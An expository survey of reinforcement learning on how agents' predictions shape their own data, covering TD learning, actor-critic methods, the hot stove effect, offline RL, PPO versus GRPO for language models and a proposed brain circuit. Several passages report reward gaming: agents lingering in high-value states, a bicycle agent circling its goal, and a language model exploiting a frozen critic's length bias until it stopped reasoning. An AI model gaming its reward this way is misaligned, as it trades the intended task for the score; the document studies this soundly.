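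Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and SARSA on a grid with a cliff along one side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent picks a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off. One random move in four leads over the edge, so each step beside the cliff carries a 2.5% chance of falling, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5, not counting the walk back. SARSA learns a longer path further from the cliff and earns more reward per episode during training. Both methods are correct, because they predict the returns of different policies. If the agent gradually stops exploring, both arrive at the shortest path.

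Taking the maximum also favours estimates that happen to be too high. In another example from the textbook, an agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 or move to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Moving there is always a mistake, but some of the noisy estimates will be above 0, and Q-learning uses the highest, so at first it usually moved there. Double Q-learning almost removed the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value.

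An actor-critic method represents the policy separately. The actor has its own parameters $\theta$, which determine the probability $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ of each action. In the simplest version, the critic learns state values by TD(0), and the same TD error trains the actor:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\,\delta_t\,\nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t,\theta)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so a positive TD error makes the agent choose that action more often. For example, an action with no immediate reward might lead from a state valued at 5 to one valued at 7. Without discounting, the TD error is 2, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action even though no reward has arrived yet. The critic is trained to predict the value of the actor's current policy.

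Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for a predictor that bootstraps. A learner can instead wait for the observed return and subtract the predicted value from it, which makes the updates less noisy. The prediction then serves only as a baseline. Even a bad baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because action probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

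An inaccurate bootstrapping critic, by contrast, can push the actor in the wrong direction on average.

### A room with two levers

Suppose an agent in a corridor can either leave through an exit, for a reward of 7, or enter a room with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 10, the right lever gives a reward of 2, and pulling either one ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

The room's value depends on what the agent will do inside. It is 6 if the agent pulls a lever at random, 10 if it always pulls the left one and 2 if it always pulls the right one. An agent that pulls at random and correctly values the room at 6 should take the exit. But if it learns to always pull the left lever, its prediction of 6 becomes too low, and it should go in.

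Changing the prediction therefore changes the policy, which changes both the true value and the data the agent learns from. An agent that always takes the exit gets no further evidence about the room. Monte Carlo learning has the same loop. Its targets contain only observed rewards, but when the agent uses its predictions to choose actions, those predictions also determine which rewards it observes.

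A supervised learner on a fixed dataset has no such loop. If an image classifier mistakes a dog for a wolf, the photograph is still labelled "dog" and comes up again in the next pass through the data.

### Three meanings of "self-fulfilling"

People may call a prediction self-fulfilling for three different reasons.

One is self-copying, where the learner copies a prediction into its own target. Suppose the room also lets the agent wait, which brings no reward and leaves it where it is. If a Q-learning agent wrongly values waiting at 20, the highest estimate in the room is 20, so the target for waiting is also 20 and the TD error is 0. As in the two-state loop described earlier, the agent can wait forever without correcting the estimate, unless later rewards are discounted. (In a brain circuit that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed, the copying can be complete.)

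A self-fulfilling prediction, in the strict sense, helps to cause the event it predicts. If we ignore waiting, an agent in the room that values the left lever at 0 and the right one at 2 pulls the right lever. It predicts a return of 2 and gets 2. Another agent values the levers at 10 and 2, so it pulls the left one, predicts 10 and gets 10. Both forecasts for the room are correct because each agent acts on the estimates behind its forecast. Predictions can also come true through other people's reactions, as when a forecast of a shortage leads shoppers to empty the shelves.

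The remaining case is a self-confirming error, in which a false prediction leads the agent to avoid the actions that would correct it. The first agent's estimate of 0 for the left lever is wrong by 10, and it stays wrong unless the agent pulls that lever. If this agent starts in the corridor, it values the room at 2 and takes the exit, so it never reaches the lever.

These cases need different remedies. Discounting can correct a self-copied value, as can a time limit after which the learner counts the rewards it actually received. To correct a self-confirming error, the learner must behave differently. A self-fulfilling forecast that is already accurate has no prediction error to correct, so the remaining question is whether another policy would have done better.

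### When acting on values leads to the best policy

Under ideal conditions, acting on predicted values leads to the best possible policy. The proof starts with the policy improvement theorem, which goes back to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard in the 1950s and 1960s. Let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the true value of an action under the current policy $\pi$. Suppose a new policy $\pi'$ chooses, in every state, an action at least as good as following the old policy:

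$$q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge v_\pi(s)$$

Then the new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's in every state.

To see why, suppose the agent follows the new policy for one step and then goes back to the old one. By assumption, it does no worse than before. The same is true if it follows the new policy for a second step, then a third, and so on:

$$v_\pi(s) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R_{t+1} + \gamma v_\pi(S_{t+1})] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 v_\pi(S_{t+2})] \le \cdots \le v_{\pi'}(s)$$

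where every average starts from state $s$.

A greedy policy always meets the condition. If switching to it brings no improvement in any state, the values must satisfy

$$v_\pi(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation, and only the values of an optimal policy solve it. So if a policy's values are exact for every action and it always takes the action with the highest value, the policy is optimal. With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many policies, so alternating between evaluating the policy exactly and making it greedy must reach an optimal one.

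This rules out the agent that always pulls the right lever. Its forecast of 2 for the room is exact, but it has the wrong value for the left lever. An agent can therefore predict its own future perfectly and still act badly if it is wrong about the actions it doesn't take.

Acting on an accurate prediction can also make it false. In a four-by-four grid from Sutton and Barto, an agent receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches either of two opposite corners. Starting from one of the other corners, an agent that moves at random needs 22 moves on average. An agent that uses the random policy's values to choose its moves needs only 3. Sutton and Barto describe a general pattern in which making the policy greedy usually makes the values wrong for the new policy, and once the values are corrected, the policy is usually no longer greedy. The policy and values both stop changing only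 when they are optimal.

The values don't always have to be exact. In the same grid, with all estimates starting at zero, the greedy choices were already optimal after three rounds of evaluation. The estimate for that corner was still −3 instead of −22, but the actions were ranked correctly.

A learning agent starts with inexact values, but Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal ones if the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action and the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. SARSA does too if the policy also becomes greedy in the limit. Suppose the agent in the lever room values the left lever at 0 and the right at 2, and picks a lever at random on 10% of its visits. It then pulls the left lever on 5% of visits. With a step size of 0.1, three pulls raise the left lever's estimate from 0 to 2.71, which takes about 60 visits on average. The agent then prefers the left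 lever, and its estimate climbs towards 10.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The agent keeps trying every action in every state. If it stops, a self-confirming error can last forever.
- Each value has its own table entry. With shared parameters, correcting one value can spoil another, and off-policy learning can diverge.
- Rewards are discounted, or episodes are sure to end. Otherwise a self-copied value can persist, like the value of waiting in the room.
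- The state includes everything that affects later reward.
- Fixed rules determine the rewards and the results of actions. This fails if other people change their behaviour in response to the predictions.
- The reward comes from outside the predictor.

### Treating a forecast as reward

A state's value already includes later rewards. If a designer gives the agent this value as reward, the agent gets credit for later events before they happen, and gets that credit again at every step it spends in the state.

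*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can go. In the waiting state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The agent then reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is $-1$ per step. It can stay there or continue to the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the waiting state. The aim is to maximize average reward per step, and the best policy is always to move on. With $M$ at 100 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, this policy averages about 0.97 per step.

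Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, because reaching it is a good sign. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step. Going round the full cycle earns only about 1.03 per step, because leaving the waiting state takes 100 steps on average. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

To describe milder forms of the mistake, Marklund and colleagues mix the true reward $r$ with the optimal value function $V_*$:

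$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Rescaling $\hat r$ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. They prove that for any fixed $\beta$ above 0, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough, because the stepping stone is worth about 97 more than the waiting state. The forecast $V_*$ is exactly right in this example, so better prediction wouldn't help.

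TD errors also contain predicted values, but as the difference $\gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$. Without discounting, an agent gains from this term when it enters a promising state, loses the same amount when it leaves and gains nothing by staying. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that extra rewards of this form don't change which policies are best. An early bicycle-riding agent was rewarded for getting closer to its goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

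Learning reward functions from human choices is prone to the same confusion. In *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, a robot has to reach a treasure in a grid. People would probably prefer a short path towards the treasure to one leading away from it, even if neither gets there. A common method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each path, so it treats squares near the treasure as rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns the value function plus a constant if people choose by expected later reward and the data compare single steps from the same state and link all the states. As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy had proposed in 2024 learning a reward function and a value function separately, and scoring each path by its rewards plus the value of its last state.

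The problem has occurred in practice. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent, trained on a reward function learned from people, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise when agents can't revisit highly rewarding states often but can linger in states with high value and low reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

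### Predicted success as a reward for robots

Wu and colleagues used their model's predictions of a robot's success as rewards for further training. They saw that paying the predicted probability $\hat p$ at every step would favour long attempts. A robot that hovered at $\hat p = 0.95$ would earn 0.95 per step for as long as it delayed finishing. They paid $\hat p - 1$ instead, so hovering costs 0.05 per step and the robot does better to finish. (The opposite problem could arise if the robot were able to end an attempt by failing. At $\hat p = 0.1$ each further step costs 0.9, so failing quickly might be its best option.)

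A success probability also depends on the robot's policy, so it goes out of date as the robot improves. Wu and colleagues therefore kept retraining the predictor on new attempts. On real robots, this raised overall success rates by 20% to 26% over the initial policies. In unfamiliar conditions, the result was 15% to 20% better than with a fixed predictor.

Bootstrapped critics are common in robotics research. The long-horizon methods for simulated robots described earlier rely heavily on them, partly because they let an agent combine pieces of different recordings. Attempts on real robots are also slow to collect, so it is worth learning from every step of each one.

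### Critics in language-model training

When a language model writes an answer, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. In many training tasks, the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy, was the standard choice for early systems trained on human feedback. As *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, PPO typically judges each action by a weighted sum of the TD errors that follow it:

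$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

This sum estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average. If $\lambda$ is 1, the sum telescopes to the observed return minus the prediction, so the critic only provides a baseline. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's later predictions also affect the result.

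Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer.

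After DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong reasoning with GRPO, most open-source developers dropped critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons: dropping the critic saves memory, simplifies training and avoids unreliable value estimates. A separate critic is often about as large as the model itself, so it roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Observed outcomes are also easy to collect for short answers, because the model can try each question many times.

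Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. On longer command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. One version of PPO using 128 attempts matched GRPO using 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. The command-line results come from a single training run for each setting.

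They explain this by bias and variance. Averaging over more attempts reduces noise, but it doesn't remove the bias from an inaccurate critic. Consistent with this, the versions of PPO that bootstrapped heavily lost their lead first. But bootstrapping may not be the main benefit, because in simulated control tasks, PPO with $\lambda$ at 1 scored almost the same as the version that bootstrapped least. The critics also trained on observed outcomes, so only the actor's advantages contained bootstrapped predictions.

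Some developers have returned to critics for long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of computation and a single final reward gives little information about individual steps. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained with PPO, partly so that its developers could penalise a faulty tool call without penalising the whole attempt. During training, its critic can use information that the model doesn't have, such as test results. *FOCUS* (2026) starts extra attempts from the intermediate points where they should improve the critic most. With the same generation budget per step, it beat the strongest alternative by 7.2 points on a difficult search benchmark.

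A critic's prediction can even replace the final reward. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic on about 560,000 attempts at maths problems with known results, froze it and used its prediction at the end of each answer as the only reward. The critic tended to give longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct. With the raw score as reward, the model exploited this error: its answers became 73% shorter within 100 training steps, and it stopped reasoning. It couldn't gain reward by staying in a promising state, which worked in the three-state example, because it received the prediction only once per answer.

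Correcting the score for length helped at first. Accuracy on a maths competition peaked at 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for training on real results, but every such run later declined. Training became stable when Li and colleagues also rounded the corrected score to 0 or 1, which removed any benefit from pushing it further above the threshold. Average accuracy on four test sets rose from 40.0% to 41.1% with the rounded score and to 41.8% with real results. These gains are too small to show that the frozen critic is as good as real results.

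GRPO's advantages contain no predicted values, so the model doesn't learn from its own predictions of reward. But it still learns only from the answers it writes. If every attempt at a question fails, all the advantages are zero, and the model gets no evidence about solutions it didn't try.

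## Mistaken values that behaviour preserves or corrects

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The safe one always gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, so it averages 2 and is the better choice. The agent tries each option once, values each at the average reward it has received from that option so far, and from then on takes the option with the higher estimate.

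If the first risky trial pays 0, the agent values the risky option at 0 and the safe one at 1. It takes the safe option every time after that, so the estimate of 0 never changes. This self-confirming error costs the agent an average of 1 per choice for as long as it goes on choosing. If the first risky trial pays 4, the estimate is again wrong by 2, but now the agent takes the risky option again, gets some zeros, and its estimate falls towards 2. (An early run of zeros can still put it off. About 54% of such agents end up with the safe option forever, nearly all of them because of the first trial.)

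Overvaluing a bad option does less damage. Suppose an option always gives a reward of 0, but the agent initially values it at 3. With a step size of 0.5, two trials lower the estimate to 0.75, and the agent goes back to the safe option. By then, the mistake has reduced its total reward by 2.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. They showed that any process that repeats successful actions is biased against risky and unfamiliar alternatives. People and organisations can therefore look risk-averse without disliking risk. The agent in the example usually ends up avoiding the risky option, even though its objective is average reward alone.

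Denrell and March also found that worse learning can reduce the bias. An agent that learns slowly or imprecisely, or has an unreliable memory, is less likely to give up on a good option after a bad start. Suppose the agent starts by valuing the risky option at 2 and uses a step size of 0.1. A first payment of 0 lowers the estimate only to 1.8, so the agent tries again. But slow learning also prolongs bad choices. With this step size, the agent needs 11 trials instead of two to give up on the option it valued at 3, which always pays 0.

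The bias can arise even if the agent doesn't avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the samples is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below 0. An early average of 1 shrinks to about 1/6 after ten more samples, whereas an early average of −1 shrinks only to about −2/3 after one more. The bias disappears as the number of samples grows.

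A Bayesian learner takes the size of its sample into account, and its beliefs are right on average if its initial assumptions are correct. But Denrell proves that when payoffs and initial beliefs follow normal distributions, and better early results lead to larger samples, more than half of such learners end up expecting a lower payoff than they did at the start.

Researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts a stranger rarely gives the stranger a chance to prove them wrong. Online reviews can have the same problem. Customers avoid a product with bad reviews, so few new reviews correct the old ones.

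### Exploration and optimistic starting values

The usual remedy is exploration. As in the lever room, an agent that chooses at random 10% of the time eventually corrects its estimate and switches to the better option. But it still takes the safe option 5% of the time, which lowers its average reward by 0.05 per choice. Random exploration also tries clearly terrible options as often as uncertain ones.

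A standard textbook test uses 2,000 random problems with ten options each. An agent that always took the option with the highest estimate found the best option in only about a third of the problems. Its reward was about 1 per step, compared with about 1.55 for always taking the best option. An agent that chose at random 10% of the time usually found the best option, but couldn't take it more than 91% of the time because it kept choosing at random.

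A more selective method adds a bonus for uncertainty. The agent takes the option with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $t$ is the time step, $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried option $a$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. With $c$ at 2, the agent with the unlucky first trial returns to the risky option after a few safe choices. This works well for a handful of options. It is harder to apply when there are too many states to visit each one repeatedly.

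Alternatively, the designer can start the agent with optimistic estimates. If both estimates begin at 5, every reward is lower than estimated, so the agent keeps trying both options. With a step size of 0.1, the first zero lowers the risky estimate only to 4.5, and it would take 16 zeros in a row to bring it below 1.

Optimistic starting values reduce reward early on, because the agent has to try every bad option until its estimate has fallen. Their effect is also temporary. Once the risky option's estimate has settled near 2, seven zeros in a row bring it below 1, and an agent that doesn't explore will never try that option again. With a fixed step size, such a run is bound to happen eventually. Optimistic starting values also don't help if the rewards change after the agent has stopped trying an option.

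### The maximum of noisy estimates

Trying an action can correct an overestimate of its value, but temporal-difference learning may copy the error to other states first. Suppose a state offers two actions, both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With ten actions worth 0 and independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54, even though each estimate is right on average.

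Q-learning puts this maximum into its target, so the bias passes to the previous state. If that state also has two actions with equally noisy estimates, its maximum adds another 0.5. Over a long path of such states, with all rewards at 0 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bias is 0.5 in the last state, 0.95 in the one before and about 1.36 in the one before that. Further back, it approaches 5, or 50 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. A Monte Carlo learner that picks its highest estimate will also overestimate that action's value, but its targets contain only observed rewards, so the error doesn't spread to earlier states.

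Double Q-learning avoids this bias by picking the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another, independent set. In the example with two worthless actions, the estimated value then averages 0.

The double estimator can be too low, though. Suppose the two actions are really worth 1 and 0, with the same errors as before. The true maximum is 1, but the ordinary maximum averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. The double estimator picks the worse action one time in four, so it averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too low. Double DQN, the usual version for neural networks, picks the action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are related and some of the upward bias can remain.

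### Actions missing from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the agent can't test an overestimate by acting on it. Suppose the room where the left lever pays 10 and the right lever pays 2 also has a third lever, which pays nothing and which nobody pulled in the recorded data. A neural network still produces an estimate for it, perhaps 15 if the lever looks like the left one. Q-learning then uses 15 as the target for entering the room.

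An agent that could act would pull the third lever, receive 0 and lower its estimate. But the dataset contains no pull of that lever, and training on it again only makes the network predict 15 for earlier states as well. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the maximum can select an action outside the data, which leaves the critic with nothing to correct that action's value.

This reverses the asymmetry of the hot stove effect. When the agent chooses its own data, errors persist for the actions it undervalues. With a fixed dataset, both overestimates and underestimates persist for actions missing from the data, and taking the maximum over estimated values selects the overvalued ones.

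Most offline methods therefore make the agent more pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. Some lower the estimates for actions that the data don't contain, and others keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Implicit Q-learning considers only recorded actions and, like Transitive RL, replaces the maximum with a regression weighted towards higher values. These methods would protect the agent from a worthless third lever, but if that lever gave a reward of 20, they would also tend to keep the agent from discovering it.

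### The tandem experiments

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much an agent gains from acting on its own predictions. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision.

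The tandem version pairs two Double DQN agents with the same network design but different random starting weights. The active agent plays an Atari game for 200 million steps and learns from its own play. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. If learning depended only on the data, both agents should learn about equally well.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. They gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training continued.

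To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but most of the performance gap remained. In all but the easiest games, it still failed to learn well from the same targets that had worked for the active agent.

In a second design, called the forked tandem, they trained one agent normally and then made a passive copy with identical weights. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. The copy therefore started out skilled and learned from data produced by its own initial policy. In all but the easiest games, its performance soon collapsed.

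The same happened when the copy learned by ordinary regression on observed returns, without bootstrapping or taking a maximum. It predicted the recorded returns accurately, but its estimates for rarely taken actions were poor and sometimes too high. When the researchers let it play, it took some of those overvalued actions. Low error on the recorded data did not guarantee good play, because each agent's choices determine which states it meets.

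Replacing 10–20% of the passive agent's training data with data from its own play substantially reduced the gap, and an equal mix of the two eliminated it. Making the active agent's choices more random also helped, since the data then covered more actions. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

These results are good evidence that acting on predictions also corrects them, though many of the detailed tests used only four games. They do not show that a fixed dataset can never be enough. The agents used no special offline methods and drew on the latest million transitions, while earlier researchers had obtained strong results from datasets containing all 200 million transitions of a training run. Ostrovski and colleagues only conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data.

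### Later work on self-correction

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) suggests part of the explanation. A single update on 32 transitions changed a network's preferred action in a significant share of all states. A passive copy's policy can therefore quickly diverge from the policy that produced its data, and the data don't correct the change.

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, tested whether the passive agent's own play in the mixing experiment had helped only by adding variety. Both agents learned from one shared pool of data, so they trained on the same variety of experience. The active agent produced 90% of the pool and the passive agent 10%. Across 55 Atari games, the passive agent still did significantly worse, so the amount of data that came from an agent's own decisions mattered in itself.

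This affects groups of agents that share their experience to explore more widely. Lin and colleagues trained groups of ten agents, each producing a tenth of the shared data. In most games, the individual agents did worse than one agent trained alone on the same total amount of data. Letting the group vote on each action often made up for the loss, which may be why earlier researchers had overlooked it.

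Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the tandem comparison with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. Over 31 simulated robot and game tasks, passive agents, which learned only from another agent's data, generally did worse. A policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the model, such as imagined rewards that don't exist. An active agent visits states where its model predicts high reward, so it collects the data that correct those mistakes. A passive agent's mistakes are exposed only when it is tested, and it often ends up in unfamiliar states then.

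Adding about 10% of the passive agent's own experience was generally enough to restore its performance. When the agent collected data only after its model had begun to make unusually large errors, 5.67% was enough on average. Data from deliberate exploration also helped, but expert demonstrations alone made the problem worse because they covered too few situations. An exception was a simplified version of Space Invaders, where the passive agent learned faster than the active one because it had access to high-scoring games from the start.

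### Stable mistakes and endless switching

Exploration can fail to correct mistaken values when states share parameters. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives an example with five states. From state A, the agent can go left through B and then D, for a total reward of 0, or right through C and then E, for a total of 2. The agent has one estimate for both B and E, and another for both C and D. At A, it goes to whichever of B and C has the higher estimate.

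If the agent always goes left, it visits only B and D, so it fits the shared estimates to those two states, and its estimate for C is really the value of D. If it always goes right, its estimate for B is really the value of E. The outcome depends on how the rewards are spread along the two paths. In all three versions below, B is worth 0 and C is worth 2.

| True values of D and E | Estimates for B and C after always going left | Estimates for B and C after always going right | Outcome |
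|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 1, so it goes right | 3 and 2, so it goes left | It switches forever |
| −1 and −1 | 0 and −1, so it stays left | −1 and 2, so it stays right | Either path is stable |
| −1 and 3 | 0 and −1, so it stays left | 3 and 2, so it goes left | It always ends up going left |

In the last version, the agent settles on the worse path even if it starts on the better one. Its predictions are exactly right for every state it visits, but the policy improvement theorem doesn't help because the values of the actions it rejects are wrong. More exploration wouldn't help either, because if the agent goes right on a fraction $\rho$ of its trips, the best-fitting estimates are $3\rho$ for B and $3\rho - 1$ for C, so B looks better by 1 whatever $\rho$ is.

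Young and Sutton's calculation uses true returns, so none of these outcomes depends on bootstrapping. They also ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, one with a Monte Carlo critic and one with a TD(0) critic. All three consistently chose the worse path in the last version. In the first version, Q-learning kept switching between the two paths, while the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of them.

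DQN's result depended on the size of its network. A network with four hidden units learned the better path in every version. One with two usually settled on the worse path in the last version, but in 7 of 30 runs it kept switching. In the version with two stable outcomes, every run of the small network eventually found the better path. The examples are tiny, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Young and Sutton argue that the problem will still matter for large networks, because the real world is more complex than any agent can represent.

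Later work shows that the way an agent collects its data affects what linear Q-learning can learn. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) gives an example in which the learning equations have no solution, one solution or several, depending on how often the agent explores. In another example, more exploration creates a solution with the best policy, but Q-learning can't converge to it. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) describes failures that can occur when the agent's choices during training don't depend on its value estimates, and shows in an example that a suitably optimistic policy prevents them.

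Estimates can also grow without limit when large weights make the agent greedier and it acts on its own errors. According to *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the weights in linear Q-learning stay bounded if the agent's choices remain random enough as the weights grow, though the policy may still be poor.

### Which failures depend on bootstrapping

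Both this unlimited growth and the spread of overestimates to earlier states depend on bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also amplified the overestimation in the tandem experiments, though it wasn't the main cause of the passive agent's failure. The hot stove effect can happen to any learner that chooses its own data, even without bootstrapping. In the example with the safe and risky options, each choice brings a single immediate reward, so there is no later prediction to bootstrap from. Errors in the values of actions missing from the data can mislead any agent that acts on values learned from someone else's data, as the regression on observed returns showed.

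An agent can avoid Young and Sutton's traps by not using value estimates to choose actions. Monte Carlo policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action directly, using the returns that followed it. On average, the updates follow the true gradient of expected return, so the best policy that the agent can represent is always a stable solution. However, the updates are noisier, and the agent may settle on a policy that is only locally best. It also still learns only from the actions it takes, so after a few bad results it may almost stop trying the risky option.

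## A predictor whose output becomes its own target

In textbook temporal-difference learning, the target combines an external reward with the learner's own next prediction. Steven Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit in which, most of the time, the learner's own prediction is the entire target. He thinks the brain contains dozens to hundreds of these circuits, one of which acts as a critic. Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, studies the brain's learning algorithms to find out how people could safely build AI that learns in a similar way. He first published the model in 2022 and last revised it in June 2026. He worked out the model by reasoning and did not simulate it.

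### Digestive enzymes and a two-way switch

The model starts with a short-term predictor, a supervised learner that predicts a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. For example, a golfer who often gets hit in the face just after someone shouts "Fore!" learns to flinch at the shout, and each blow supplies the label. The predictor's input, which Byrnes calls the context, corresponds to the state in reinforcement learning and can include anything the animal senses, does, thinks or plans.

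A meal may be ten minutes away, though, and digestion is faster if the body starts producing enzymes beforehand. To get long-range predictions from a predictor that looks only 0.3 seconds ahead, Byrnes adds a switch. Innate circuitry controls it and puts it in one of two modes:

- In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's output sets enzyme production. The same output also goes back to the predictor as its target.
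- In override mode, the innate circuitry sets both production and the target, whatever the predictor's output. It turns production up if the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, and turns it off if production has gone on for a long time without food.

The switch defers most of the time. (Enzymes are only an illustration, and Byrnes makes no claim about how the body really regulates them. He also expects that a real brain would blend the two sources in varying proportions.)

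Let $f(c)$ be the predictor's output in context $c$, from 0 for no enzymes to 1 for full production, and let one time step be 0.3 seconds. If $y_{t+1}$ is the actual level of production one step later, the update is

$$f(c_t) \leftarrow f(c_t) + \alpha\,[\,y_{t+1} - f(c_t)\,]$$

Suppose a worm digs in the seabed for several minutes, so its context stays the same, and the predictor's output in that context is 0.2. While the switch defers to the predictor, production is also 0.2, so the target is 0.2, the error is 0, and the output stays the same however long the worm digs. Then the worm finds food, and an override sets production to 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the override lasts another step, the output rises to 0.8. The next time the worm digs, the circuit produces enzymes at 0.8 from the beginning, before any food arrives.

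If the context changes, the predictor can learn without an override. Suppose its output is 0.2 in one context and 0.8 in the next. The target for the earlier context is 0.8, so the output there rises halfway, to 0.5, while the output in the later context stays at 0.8. The Saturday weather forecasts worked the same way.

### Why the prediction comes true

The circuit's unusual behaviour follows from a short argument:

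1. The predictor's target is the system's actual output a moment later.
2. Without an override, the system's actual output is the predictor's own output.
3. So until an override comes, the predictor is predicting itself. If its output stays steady, its prediction comes true.
4. This holds for any steady output, so deferring can't reveal whether the level is right.
5. So only overrides tie the output to anything outside the circuit.

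The first two statements describe how the circuit is built, and the rest follow from them. So anyone who rejects the conclusion for real animals must deny that their brains contain such a circuit, or add something to it.

Discounting would be one such addition, because it would make the output slowly decay to 0 when there are no overrides, as in the two-state loop. Byrnes leaves it out for simplicity but says the brain may use it.

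The same problem arises when the context changes. Suppose an animal alternates between two contexts whose outputs are 0.2 and 0.8, and no override comes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first output moves to 0.5, the second to 0.65, then the first to 0.575, until both settle at 0.6. The errors are then zero, although the animal has learned nothing about food. The final level depends only on where the two outputs started and which one the circuit updated first.

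Someone holding a cracker expects to salivate, and according to the model that expectation produces the saliva. Byrnes calls such cases self-fulfilling prophecies. The forecast of salivation is correct even if the cracker turns out to be made of plastic. But the output should also predict whether food is coming, and it can't make that prediction come true.

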